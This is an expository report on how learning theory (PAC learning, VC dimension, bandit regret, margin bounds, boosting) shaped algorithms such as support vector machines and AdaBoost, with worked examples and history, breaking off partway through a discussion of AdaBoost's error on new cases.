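# How learning theory has shaped practical machine learning algorithms

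## What learning theory proves and three ways a theorem can reach an engineer

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from data instead of having a person write them. A spam filter, for example, can learn from mail that has already been sorted. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data and computation such programs need and how much error remains after they learn. It has two main roots. Around 1970, the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when frequencies in a sample closely approximate true probabilities. In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which rules a computer can learn in a feasible number of steps. Later branches cover programs that must act while they learn, such as one that chooses which advertisement to show.

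Engineers have used learning theory for decades to classify images, play board games, train neural networks and protect personal records. How closely a working system still matches the theorem behind it has to be judged separately for each method, which requires a few definitions.

### Error on the examples and error on new data

A program that learns from examples has two error rates. Its training error is the share of those examples that its rule gets wrong, which anyone can calculate. Its error on new data, which is the one that matters, is the share the rule would get wrong among fresh cases from the same source. Nobody can compute this exactly without knowing the full distribution of cases.

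Training error and error on new cases can differ widely. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes a "notebook classifier", which writes down the answers to a certain number of examples and gives one fixed answer for everything else. Its training error is zero as long as the examples fit in the notebook, but if the cases divide evenly between two classes, it gets half of all new ones wrong. Burges calls a learning machine's ability to fit any training set without error its capacity, and the notebook's capacity is high.

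The gap arises because the learner picks its rule after seeing the data. If a single rule is fixed in advance, the law of large numbers ensures that its error rate on the sample approaches its true error rate as the sample grows. But a learner chooses among many rules, and with enough of them one will fit the sample by luck, just as at least one person in a thousand will probably get ten heads if each flips a coin ten times. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, therefore looked for conditions under which the largest gap between frequency and probability across an entire class of events shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

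### PAC learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, added a limit on computing time and built a definition of learning around it. This is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern version, which differs from Valiant's in some details. An unknown target rule belongs to a known class of candidate rules. The learner receives correctly labeled cases drawn independently from a probability distribution, which it does not know and which may be any distribution. It then returns a rule of its own. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution.

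The "approximately" is needed because some cases are so rare that no reasonable sample will contain them, and the "probably" is needed because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

For a finite class of rules there is a simple formula for the number of examples that suffices. If H is the set of candidate rules and |H| their number, then any learner that returns a rule in agreement with all its examples succeeds once it has

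m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

of them. The proof takes three steps. Call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

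Suppose a parcel depot inherits a sorting machine that rejects some parcels by an undocumented rule. The engineers know only that the rule is a conjunction, an AND of conditions on twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a parcel is heavier than ten kilos, cylindrical or wrapped in plastic. Each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^20 possible rules, about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 22. For an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence, the engineers need 20 × (21.97 + 4.61), or 532 parcels.

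Using forty attributes instead of twenty would make the class of rules 3.5 billion times larger but raise the number of parcels needed only to 971. Raising confidence from 99 to 99.99 percent requires only 92 more parcels, but reducing the error from 5 to 1 percent requires five times as many.

The formula gives the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Conjunctions have a fast method, which Valiant already had in 1984 and which Servedio presents as the elimination algorithm. It starts with a rule that demands every condition and its opposite, then removes each condition that some rejected parcel fails to meet. The remaining rule agrees with all the examples. Richer classes may have no fast method. Valiant's evidence came from cryptography. If a cipher resists an attacker who can see the encryption of any message he chooses, then no efficient algorithm can learn the encrypting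 function from examples, even when there are enough examples by the formula.

### VC dimension

The formula for finite classes is useless when there are infinitely many rules, as there are in most practical classes. For example, a rule for classifying points on a sheet of paper might label everything on one side of a straight line as positive. There are infinitely many such lines, so ln |H| is infinite.

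Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the rules can label a given sample. For r points there are at most 2^r labelings. They proved that the largest number of labelings a class can produce either equals 2^r for every r or stays below a fixed power of r, plus one. Their bound on the chance of a large gap multiplies this largest number, for a sample of twice the actual size, by a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In the second case the bound goes to zero as the sample grows, because the exponential term shrinks faster than the number of labelings grows.

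The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures the capacity of a class of rules. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, meaning that its rules can label the points in every possible way. Lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle, because for each of the eight ways to label the corners positive or negative, some line separates the positives from the negatives. Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three, and Burges proves that for flat boundaries in n dimensions it is n + 1.

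A rule with only one adjustable parameter can have an infinite VC dimension, so VC dimension is not a count of parameters. Burges gives an example, which he credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker, of a rule that labels a number by the sign of a sine wave and whose only parameter is the wave's frequency.

In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected this quantity to Valiant's model in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They proved that a class has finite VC dimension if and only if some learner, with no limit on computing time, can meet the PAC criterion for every distribution with the same sample size. They also gave a sufficient sample size, the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε), where d is the VC dimension. For lines in the plane, with the depot's 5 percent error and 99 percent confidence, this is 3,851 examples.

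### Bandit problems and regret

A PAC learner has no influence on its data, but an algorithm that chooses headlines for a news site does, because it finds out how often readers click on a headline only by showing it. This is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and observes only the reward of the option it chose. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call it the most basic example of the trade-off between exploration (trying options that might give higher rewards) and exploitation (staying with the option that has done best so far).

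The usual measure is regret, the reward a learner lost compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. In the simplest version, each option has a fixed average reward. If μ* is the highest of these averages and the learner chooses option j(t) in round t, then its expected regret after T rounds is T × μ* minus the sum of the averages μ_j(t) of the options it chose. Suppose readers click on one headline 5 percent of the time and on another 4 percent. A site that always shows the worse one loses, on average, 100 clicks over 10,000 readers and 1,000 over 100,000. Regret that grows in proportion to time means that the learner keeps making mistakes. A learner that always picks whatever has done best so far can have this problem, because a few early readers who don't click may lead it to drop the better headline for good.

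If total regret grows like the square root of T, it is about 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Whenever regret grows more slowly than time, the learner is learning in the sense that its average regret per round goes to zero. People use an algorithm's answers from the start, while it is still learning, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives as a practical reason to count regret over the whole run instead of judging only the final choice.

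Some regret is unavoidable. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) cites a lower bound on the order of log T for options with fixed reward distributions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives √(AT) as the optimal rate for A options. The rates differ because the logarithm describes growth over time on one fixed problem, whereas the square root covers the hardest problem for a given T, in which the options are so close together that T rounds are barely enough to tell them apart.

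### Three more models

Online convex optimization drops the assumption that rewards have stable averages. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) describes it as a repeated game. In each round the player picks a point from a convex set (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points), then learns that round's loss function, which an adversary may have chosen, and incurs the loss at that point. The loss functions are bounded and convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in). In spam filtering, the point is the set of weights in the filter, and each email brings a new loss function. Regret is now the player's total loss minus that of the best fixed point in hindsight, for the worst sequence of loss functions. However, if no fixed filter would have done well, a player can have low regret and still let most of the spam through.

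A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an environment in which actions have lasting consequences. Each action yields a reward and moves the environment, perhaps at random, to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In chess against a fixed opponent, for example, the states are the positions. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. A bandit problem is an MDP with only one state.

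The KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions. The divergence of a fair coin from one that lands heads 90 percent of the time is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37. Since a random policy is a probability distribution over actions in each state, the KL divergence can measure how much a policy has changed.

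### What a worst-case bound covers

Most of these results are worst-case bounds, which hold for every distribution, or every sequence of losses, that the assumptions allow. An engineer can therefore use them without knowing the distribution. But because the bounds also cover the hardest problems, they can be far too pessimistic for ordinary ones.

A case from Blumer and colleagues shows how far a bound can exceed the number of examples a program needs. Suppose "medium build" means a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", and a program has to recover this rectangle from examples. It can return the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive ones. A direct argument shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, which is 480 at 5 percent error and 99 percent confidence. These rectangles have VC dimension four, for which the general formula in the same paper gives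 5,135. Both figures are correct upper limits on the number of examples this program needs, and for a typical population it may need fewer than either.

Sometimes the bound gives no useful information. Burges uses one that adds a penalty for capacity to the training error. With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the penalty exceeds 1 once the VC dimension passes about 37 percent of the sample size, but an error rate can never exceed 1. He also discusses the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training example. It has infinite VC dimension and no training error, so the bound does not apply, yet such classifiers can work well. Infinite VC dimension means that for any sample size, some data distribution will make the learner fail, but the engineer's data may come from a much easier distribution.

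The mathematical form of a bound can be useful even when the numbers it gives are not. Huggins (2013) points out in the blog post *Learning Theory* that statistical bounds on error usually fall like one over the square root of the number of examples. Doubling the data should therefore cut the error term by about 30 percent.

None of this helps when the assumptions fail. PAC bounds assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Servedio illustrates this with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

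### Inspiration, justification and guarantee

A theorem can therefore be of use to an engineer in quite different ways, and the parcel depot is enough to tell them apart.

Suppose two million parcels are waiting in the warehouse, and the engineers want to know which ones the machine will reject. They draw 532 at random, run them through the machine, apply the elimination algorithm to the results and use the learned rule on the whole backlog. Here the theorem is a *guarantee*, because its assumptions hold for the system in use and its conclusion therefore holds too. The machine's hidden rule is a conjunction, the draws are independent, and the new cases come from the same backlog as the examples. With probability at least 99 percent, the learned rule is wrong about no more than 100,000 of the two million parcels.

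Suppose instead that the engineers run the same code on the first 532 parcels off Monday's trucks and use the resulting rule on next month's deliveries. Monday's parcels are not a random sample, and next month's may be of a different kind. If the engineers still cite the theorem as a reason to trust the rule, it serves as a *justification*: a theorem about an algorithm, or about a simplified version of it, that someone offers as a reason to trust the algorithm or an explanation of why it works. It may be a good reason if trade is steady, but the theorem no longer guarantees the 5 percent figure.

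A machine at a second depot jams now and then, and nobody knows why. An engineer there has read the proof and noticed that a smaller set of candidate rules needs fewer examples, so she trains a neural network on photographs of parcels and adds a penalty that pushes it towards simpler rules. The theorem does not apply to her network, because her class of rules is infinite and the same kind of parcel sometimes jams and sometimes doesn't. The theorem served as an *inspiration*, which means that a theorem or its proof suggested the form of an algorithm, whether or not the theorem applies to the version in use. She has to try the network on test parcels to find out whether it works.

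The terms describe how a theorem relates to a use and do not rank the systems, so the network at the second depot may predict better than the rule at the first. A guarantee also covers only what its theorem concludes. The first depot's theorem limits the share of errors across the backlog, but all of those errors could fall on one customer's parcels.

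## Support vector machines and the theory of margins

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts cases into two classes with a flat boundary, which is a line in the plane and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and the SVM picks the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. This distance is called the margin.

SVMs became one of the standard classifiers of the 1990s and 2000s. The core of the algorithm is about ten years older than structural risk minimization, Vapnik's principle of dividing the candidate rules into nested classes and choosing the class with the lowest sum of training error and a capacity penalty. Still, people often cite SVMs as a product of theory, and Huggins, for instance, credits them to this principle.

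### The generalized portrait

Accounts differ over when SVMs began. Burges dates the subject to the late 1970s. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, date the solution for separable classes to 1965. Chervonenkis (2013), in *Early History of Support Vector Machines*, traces the ideas to 1962 and their first publication to 1964. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, cite an earlier article, published in 1963 by Vapnik and Aleksandr Lerner, who headed Vapnik's laboratory at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. The institute's director liked his laboratories to compete, and he let Lerner's group study pattern recognition to compete with Mark Aizerman's group, which had started first.

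Vapnik and Lerner represented each class by a "generalized portrait", a direction in space that matches members of the class better than it matches anything else, but they did not settle on one optimization problem to determine it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1964) settled on one in *On a Class of Perceptrons*. They looked for the vector of length 1 whose scalar product with every member of the class is at least c, and with every other example at most c, for the largest possible c. (The scalar product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results.) They proved that there is only one such vector and that it is a weighted sum of the examples that meet the threshold exactly, which later authors call support vectors.

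They argued that the method was certain to find a set of weights that separated the classes if one existed. Earlier training procedures for perceptrons, which weight their inputs and compare the sum with a threshold, could miss such a set. The argument did not concern error on new data. The journal received the paper on 21 February 1963, and Chervonenkis (2015) writes in *Chervonenkis's Recollections* that he and Vapnik brought probability into their work only in March of that year.

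The margin entered Vapnik and Chervonenkis's discussions of learning through Aizerman's rival laboratory. In autumn 1963 Aizerman described a theorem by Novikoff, which shows that a perceptron going through the same examples repeatedly makes at most D²/ρ² mistakes in total, where D is the diameter of the set of examples and ρ is the gap between the classes. Aizerman's group derived from this that a number of examples of the same order is sufficient for learning. The number of dimensions does not appear in this result, whereas Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound at the time grew with the dimension and covered only finite classes of rules.

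Chervonenkis found a better bound in June 1966 by studying the generalized portrait itself. Suppose we compute the portrait from l + 1 random examples, then remove one at random and recompute it. If the removed example was not a support vector, the portrait stays the same and classifies that example correctly. An error is possible only if the removed example was a support vector, which has probability k/(l + 1) when k of the examples are support vectors. The expected error of a portrait built from l examples is therefore at most the expected number of support vectors among l + 1 examples, divided by l + 1.

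Vapnik thought this too simple to publish, and it first appeared in his 1974 book with Chervonenkis. By Chervonenkis's account, though, it led him the same day to count the ways a class of rules can label a sample, and by July the two had a draft of their uniform convergence theorem. An algorithm thus helped to produce the theory, and Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that their 1968 announcement already presents a uniform law of large numbers as necessary for constructing learning algorithms.

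### The maximum-margin problem and its dual

In 1973 Vapnik, Chervonenkis and their co-authors added the version that SVMs use today, in which the boundary runs midway between the two classes. Give each example x_i a label y_i of +1 or −1, and write the boundary as w·x + b = 0, where w·x is a scalar product. A point x lies at distance |w·x + b| / |w| from it. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it is, so one can fix the scale by requiring w·x + b to equal +1 or −1 at the nearest examples. The margin is then 1/|w|. This is the convention of Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*; Burges uses the word for the whole gap between the classes, 2/|w|. Under either convention, the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

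minimize ½|w|² subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

A problem like this has no false minima for a program to get stuck in, and standard software solves it. It also has a second form, the dual, which turned out to matter more. Attach a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 to each constraint and form

L = ½|w|² − Σ α_i [y_i(w·x_i + b) − 1].

At the solution L is at a minimum in w and b. Setting its derivative in w to zero gives w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, and its derivative in b gives Σ α_i y_i = 0. Substituting both into L leaves a problem in the multipliers alone:

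maximize Σ α_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j (x_i·x_j), with every α_i ≥ 0 and Σ α_i y_i = 0.

At the optimum, each product α_i [y_i(w·x_i + b) − 1] is zero, so the examples with positive multipliers α_i, called support vectors, all lie exactly at the margin. Suppose a negative example lies at 1 on a number line and positive ones lie at 3 and 5. The boundary is at 2, with w = 1, b = −2 and a margin of 1. The examples at 1 and 3 each have a multiplier of ½, which gives w = ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. The example at 5 has a multiplier of zero, and deleting it would not change the boundary.

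In the dual form, the examples appear only in scalar products with each other. The 1964 paper already had this feature, which Gammerman and Vovk trace to the institute having only analogue computers, into which entering data was laborious. It was easiest to compute the scalar products by hand or on a calculator and set the resistors to match. After digital computers arrived in 1964, the dual form lost much of its appeal for decades.

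### Kernels

A flat boundary is often too simple. One remedy is to compute new features from each example, such as products of its coordinates, and look for a flat boundary in the space of those features. This corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space. The number of features soon becomes unmanageable. A polynomial of degree two in the 256 pixels of a small image has about 33,000 terms, and one of degree four has about 186 million (Cortes and Vapnik round this up to a billion).

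A kernel is a function that returns the scalar product of two feature vectors without computing the features. Take u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), and let the features of a point (a, b) be a², √2·ab and b². The feature vectors are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their scalar product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Squaring u·v = 5 also gives 25 but takes less computation, and the difference grows with the degree of the polynomial. Since the dual needs only scalar products, one can replace x_i·x_j with a kernel K(x_i, x_j) throughout and never write down w. The kernel must satisfy the condition in Mercer's theorem, which ensures that it is a scalar product in some feature space.

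Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer, who worked in a rival laboratory, had used kernel functions in 1964. By 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis had derived the dual and recommended working in a feature space. Gammerman and Vovk observe that only one step remained. That step, using kernels in the dual, took almost twenty years.

Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, describes how Vapnik's algorithm came to use kernels at Bell Labs. She had become interested in margins through an algorithm by the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, decided to program Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley. When the linear version had some success, Vapnik suggested adding products of features, and Guyon proposed the kernels of the 1964 paper instead. Vapnik resisted at first because the kernels' inventors had belonged to the competing team, but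 Boser tried them anyway.

The basic algorithm did not come from a theorem about error on new data, but theory gave a reason to trust it in very large feature spaces. The 1966 bound depends on the number of support vectors, not on the number of dimensions. In this report's terms, that is a justification. Boser and colleagues made no stronger claim for the margin itself, and warned that the boundary with the largest margin might not perform best on new data.

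### The soft margin

The 1992 algorithm separated all the training examples if it could, so a single mislabeled example near the boundary could pull the boundary far out of place. Boser and colleagues suggested finding such examples by their large multipliers and deleting them. Cortes and Vapnik changed the optimization problem instead. They gave each example a slack ξ_i ≥ 0, the amount by which it may fall short of its constraint. In its most common form the problem is

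minimize ½|w|² + C Σ ξ_i subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i.

An example with slack between 0 and 1 lies inside the margin but on the correct side, and one with slack above 1 is a training error. The constant C sets the price of slack. Minimizing the number of training errors would have been the more natural aim, but that problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. Total slack is an easier substitute, and in the dual the only change is that no multiplier may exceed C. (For their experiments Cortes and Vapnik penalized the square of the total slack.)

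"Support-Vector Networks" (1995) related C, the penalty on training errors, to Vapnik's trade-off between training error and capacity, because a smaller C allows more errors in return for a wider margin. The theory does not give the best value of C, so engineers usually choose it by training with several values and comparing the results on examples held back from training.

### Handwritten digits

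Cortes and Vapnik tested the method on digits from US mail, with 7,300 images for training and 2,000 for testing, each 16 by 16 pixels. They trained ten separators, one for each digit, and assigned each test image to the digit whose separator had the highest output. They compared the results with error rates from publications and their own laboratory.

| Classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| People | 2.5% |
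| Decision trees (two programs) | 16% and 17% |
| Best two-layer neural network | 6.6% |
| LeNet1, a five-layer neural network designed for digits | 5.1% |
| SVM, linear | 12.0% |
| SVM, polynomial of degree 2 | 4.7% |
| SVM, polynomials of degree 3 to 7 | 4.2% to 4.4% |

The support vector machine's lead over LeNet1 is modest, with 86 errors (4.3 percent) against 102 (5.1 percent) on 2,000 images. Cortes and Vapnik had also centered, straightened and smoothed the images first. The results for different polynomial degrees are more informative. From degree three to degree seven, the number of features grew by a factor of millions, yet the error barely changed and the average number of support vectors rose only from 148 to 190.

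These counts let them check the 1966 bound. No separator had enough support vectors to raise the bound above 3 percent, and none had a test error above 1.5 percent. As they state it, the theorem covers examples that the boundary separates without error, and not all their separators met this condition. Chervonenkis's argument still works with a soft margin if every example with slack is counted as a support vector, as they did, because removing any other example leaves the boundary in place. But the theorem uses the average number of support vectors over all possible samples, and they had the count from only one, so their 3 percent is an estimate of the bound.

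A larger test used 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. The two-week benchmark it belonged to left time for only one SVM, of degree four, trained on unprocessed images. Its error rate was 1.1 percent. The benchmark's organizers called this remarkable because, unlike the neural networks in the comparison, the SVM had no built-in knowledge of geometry and would have done as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The separator for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors, which gave an error bound of 4.6 percent, and its actual error was 0.63 percent.

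### The margin bound

Vapnik's other argument for wide margins concerns capacity. Flat boundaries in n dimensions have a VC dimension of n + 1, so with 186 million features and a few thousand examples the usual bounds give no useful guarantee. The capacity is much smaller for boundaries that must keep a minimum margin from the examples.

To see why, suppose that all examples lie within distance R of the origin, that boundaries pass through the origin, and that for each possible labeling of h examples, some boundary separates them with a margin of at least γ. Then for each labeling there is a vector w of length 1 with y_i(w·x_i) ≥ γ for all h examples. Adding these inequalities gives hγ ≤ w·Σ y_i x_i ≤ |Σ y_i x_i|, since w has length 1. If the labels are chosen by coin flips, the cross terms cancel on average, so the average of |Σ y_i x_i|² is Σ |x_i|², which is at most hR². At least one labeling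 must therefore give |Σ y_i x_i| ≤ √h × R. For that labeling hγ ≤ √h × R, so h ≤ R²/γ².

The lecture slides *SVM Tutorial* give the general bound for boundaries anywhere in d dimensions. The VC dimension is at most 1 + min(d, D²/M²), where D is the diameter of the sphere that holds the examples and M is the full width of the margin. With a radius of 1 and a margin of 0.1 on each side, D is 2 and M is 0.2, so the VC dimension is at most 101 in any number of dimensions.

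This is a striking result, but the error bound that follows from it is weak. Burges gives Vapnik's bound in this form: with probability 1 − η, the true error exceeds the training error by no more than

√( [h(ln(2l/h) + 1) − ln(η/4)] / l ).

With h = 101, l = 7,300 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 0.29. The margin of 0.1 is only an illustration, but the number of examples matches the postal data, where single separators misclassified at most 1.5 percent of test images and the ten together a little over 4 percent. It would take about 5.7 million examples for the formula to give 1.5 percent. Burges suggested using such bounds to guide the choice between learning machines and making the final decision by experiment.

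The argument also has a logical gap. Burges wrote in 1998 that no theory yet guaranteed good performance for SVMs. One difficulty is that Vapnik's bound requires a class of rules chosen before seeing the data, but the margin is known only after training. The set of boundaries with a margin of at least 0.1 on a particular sample is not such a class, because its membership depends on the sample. A boundary that is far from the training examples may also be close to new ones.

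John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony published a corrected argument in 1998. They used a measure of capacity that counts two labelings as different only when the outputs differ by at least a set amount, so it applies to all boundaries and not just those with a margin on one sample. Because the margin is known only after training, one can list possible margins in advance, divide the permitted chance of failure among them, and then use the bound for the listed margin that fits. This adds a small term to the bound.

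The repaired bounds were valid but still loose. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) lists the constants in earlier margin bounds as "1000 or unstated", compared with 9 or 18 in its own. If a constant of 1,000 multiplies a capacity of 100, the bound on the error rate cannot fall below 1 until there are more than 100,000 examples. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) derived bounds for SVMs from a measure of how well a class of rules can fit random noise on the actual sample. A margin argument is also one explanation of AdaBoost, which combines many weak rules into a strong one.

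### Kernel methods since 2012

In late 2012 a deep neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, far ahead of the runner-up, after training on about 1.2 million labeled images. In February 2013 Huggins still described SVMs as a popular ready-made choice that needed little tuning and worked well on most data sets. The margin theorems still held, but SVMs were badly suited to training sets as large as ImageNet's.

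Part of the difficulty was computation. The dual has one multiplier for each example and one kernel value for each pair of examples, so 60,000 digits give 3.6 billion ordered pairs and 1.2 million images give 1.4 trillion. Programs can work through the examples in portions, but training time still grows steeply with the number of examples. Classifying a new case is also slow, because it involves a comparison with every support vector. The ten separators in the larger digit test had 18,162 support vectors in total.

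The other difficulty was that an engineer chooses the kernel, and therefore the features, before training. A deep network learns its features from the data, which became a great advantage for images, sound and text once there were enough examples and fast enough processors.

Kernel methods remain useful for smaller data sets, especially where experts have already worked out good features. Gaussian processes also use a kernel to measure how similar two cases are, and they return a prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty. Engineers use them to decide which experiment to run next when each one takes a lot of time or money, including which settings to try when training a neural network. Theorists also use kernels to study neural networks, because under some conditions a very wide network trained in small steps behaves almost like a kernel method.

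## Boosting, from a question in PAC theory to gradient-boosted trees

Boosting builds an accurate classifier out of many inaccurate ones. It trains a simple rule, gives more weight to the examples that the rule got wrong, trains another rule on the reweighted examples, and repeats. The final prediction is a vote among all the rules. XGBoost and similar programs, which apply the idea to decision trees, are standard tools for predicting from tables of data such as loan records. Boosting began as a question about definitions in PAC theory.

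### Weak and strong learners

In 1988 and 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant relaxed the accuracy requirement of PAC learning. Their weak learner only has to do slightly better than a coin flip, getting 51 percent of cases right, for example, but it must still do so on every distribution. They asked whether every class of rules that has a weak learner also has a strong one, meaning an ordinary PAC learner.

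Kearns argued against the obvious method, which is to run the weak learner many times and take a majority vote. The danger is that all the runs may fail on the same cases. Kearns and Valiant had also given evidence for a negative answer by showing that some classes are weakly but not strongly learnable if all cases are equally likely.

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that every weakly learnable class is also strongly learnable. The proof relies on the requirement that a weak learner beat chance on every distribution. His method trains a first rule on the original distribution. To choose each example for the second rule, it flips a coin and draws examples until it finds one that the first rule gets right (heads) or wrong (tails). The first rule is no better than chance on these examples, so the second rule must learn something new. The method trains a third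 rule only on examples where the first two disagree, then combines all three by majority vote.

If each rule has an error of at most a on its own distribution, the vote has an error of at most 3a² − 2a³. This is also the chance that at least two of three independent rules are wrong when each errs with probability a. An error of 40 percent falls to 35.2 percent. The method then treats the three-rule vote as a new weak learner and repeats the construction. Successive repetitions reduce the error to 28.4, 19.7, 10.1, 2.8 and 0.24 percent, and then to less than 0.002 percent.

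Those seven levels of nested votes can require 3^7, or 2,187, weak rules. Abe and Lozano (2008), in *Introduction to Boosting*, give this complexity as one reason the procedure was impractical. The procedure also required knowing in advance how far the weak learner would beat chance. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the hierarchy with a single vote and proved that it combined the smallest possible number of rules. But his algorithm still required knowing the weak learner's advantage, and it did not benefit when some rules did better than expected.

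### The Hedge algorithm

The practical version of boosting came from a problem about gambling. A gambler who keeps losing on horses divides a fixed sum among his friends before every race and lets them bet it for him. He wants his total loss to be close to that of the friend who turns out to be luckiest. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, solved this with an algorithm called Hedge, which generalized earlier work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth.

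Hedge gives each of N friends a weight, initially 1/N, and divides the money in proportion to the weights. Each friend's loss in a race is a number between 0 and 1. After each race, Hedge multiplies each friend's weight by β^loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a loss of 1 halves a friend's weight and a loss of 0 leaves it unchanged.

The proof compares two limits on the total weight. In each round the total shrinks at least by the factor 1 − (1 − β) × (Hedge's loss in that round). If Hedge's loss over all rounds is L, the final total is therefore at most e^(−(1−β)L). The best friend, whose loss is L*, still has a weight of β^(L*)/N, and the total cannot be smaller than this one part of it. Taking logarithms gives

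L ≤ [L* × ln(1/β) + ln N] / (1 − β).

With a suitable β, Hedge's regret over T rounds is at most √(2T ln N) + ln N. Over 1,000 races, this is about 70 for 10 friends and only about 124 for 1,000 friends. The bound holds however the losses arise, even if an adversary chooses them.

### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire turned Hedge into a boosting algorithm by treating each training example as a friend and each weak rule as a race, rather than the other way around. An example incurs a loss when a rule labels it correctly, so Hedge moves weight towards the examples that the rules get wrong.

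With a fixed β, this already gives a boosting algorithm. Freund and Schapire's conference paper of March 1995 introduced AdaBoost, which recalculates β in each round. Let ε_t be the weighted error of the rule in round t, which is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. AdaBoost sets β_t = ε_t/(1 − ε_t), multiplies the weight of each correctly labeled example by β_t, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. In the final vote, each rule has weight ln(1/β_t), so more accurate rules count for more.

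Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.1 each and the first rule gets four of them wrong. Then ε is 0.4 and β is 2/3. The combined weight of the six correct examples drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the same as that of the four wrong ones. After rescaling, each group has half the weight, so the rule's error on the new weights is exactly one half. Schapire's coin flip had the same effect, but AdaBoost does this without discarding any examples.

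The Hedge proof carries over with small changes. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the total weight by 2ε_t, which is 0.8 in the example. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the rules that labeled it correctly had at most half of the voting weight, so its own weight has shrunk by no more than the product of the √β_t. Comparing the two gives

training error ≤ product over all rounds of 2√(ε_t(1 − ε_t)) ≤ e^(−2Σγ_t²),

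where γ_t = ½ − ε_t is the rule's advantage over chance.

If every rule has a weighted error of 40 percent, then γ_t is 0.1 and the bound is e^(−0.02T). With 1,000 examples, a training error below 1/1,000 must be zero, and the bound falls below 1/1,000 at round 346. The product in the middle falls below it at round 339. Hedge with a fixed β has the weaker bound e^(−Tγ²/2), which would take 1,382 rounds.

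This bound is guaranteed for any data, since it uses errors that the program measures during the run. However, the weak rules can stop beating chance. If two identical examples have opposite labels, no rule can get both right, and AdaBoost puts more and more weight on them. Freund and Schapire expected the weak rules' errors to rise as the weights moved further from the original distribution.

### Test error after training error reaches zero

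The guarantee does not cover new cases, so Freund and Schapire used Vapnik's theory to bound the error on those. If the weak rules come from a class with VC dimension d, the final votes after T rounds come from a class with VC dimension at most 2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)). With d = 2 and T = 346, this limit is about 20,600, far too high for a useful bound from 1,000 examples. This suggested that AdaBoost should stop early, because further rounds would make the vote more complex and eventually raise its error on new cases.

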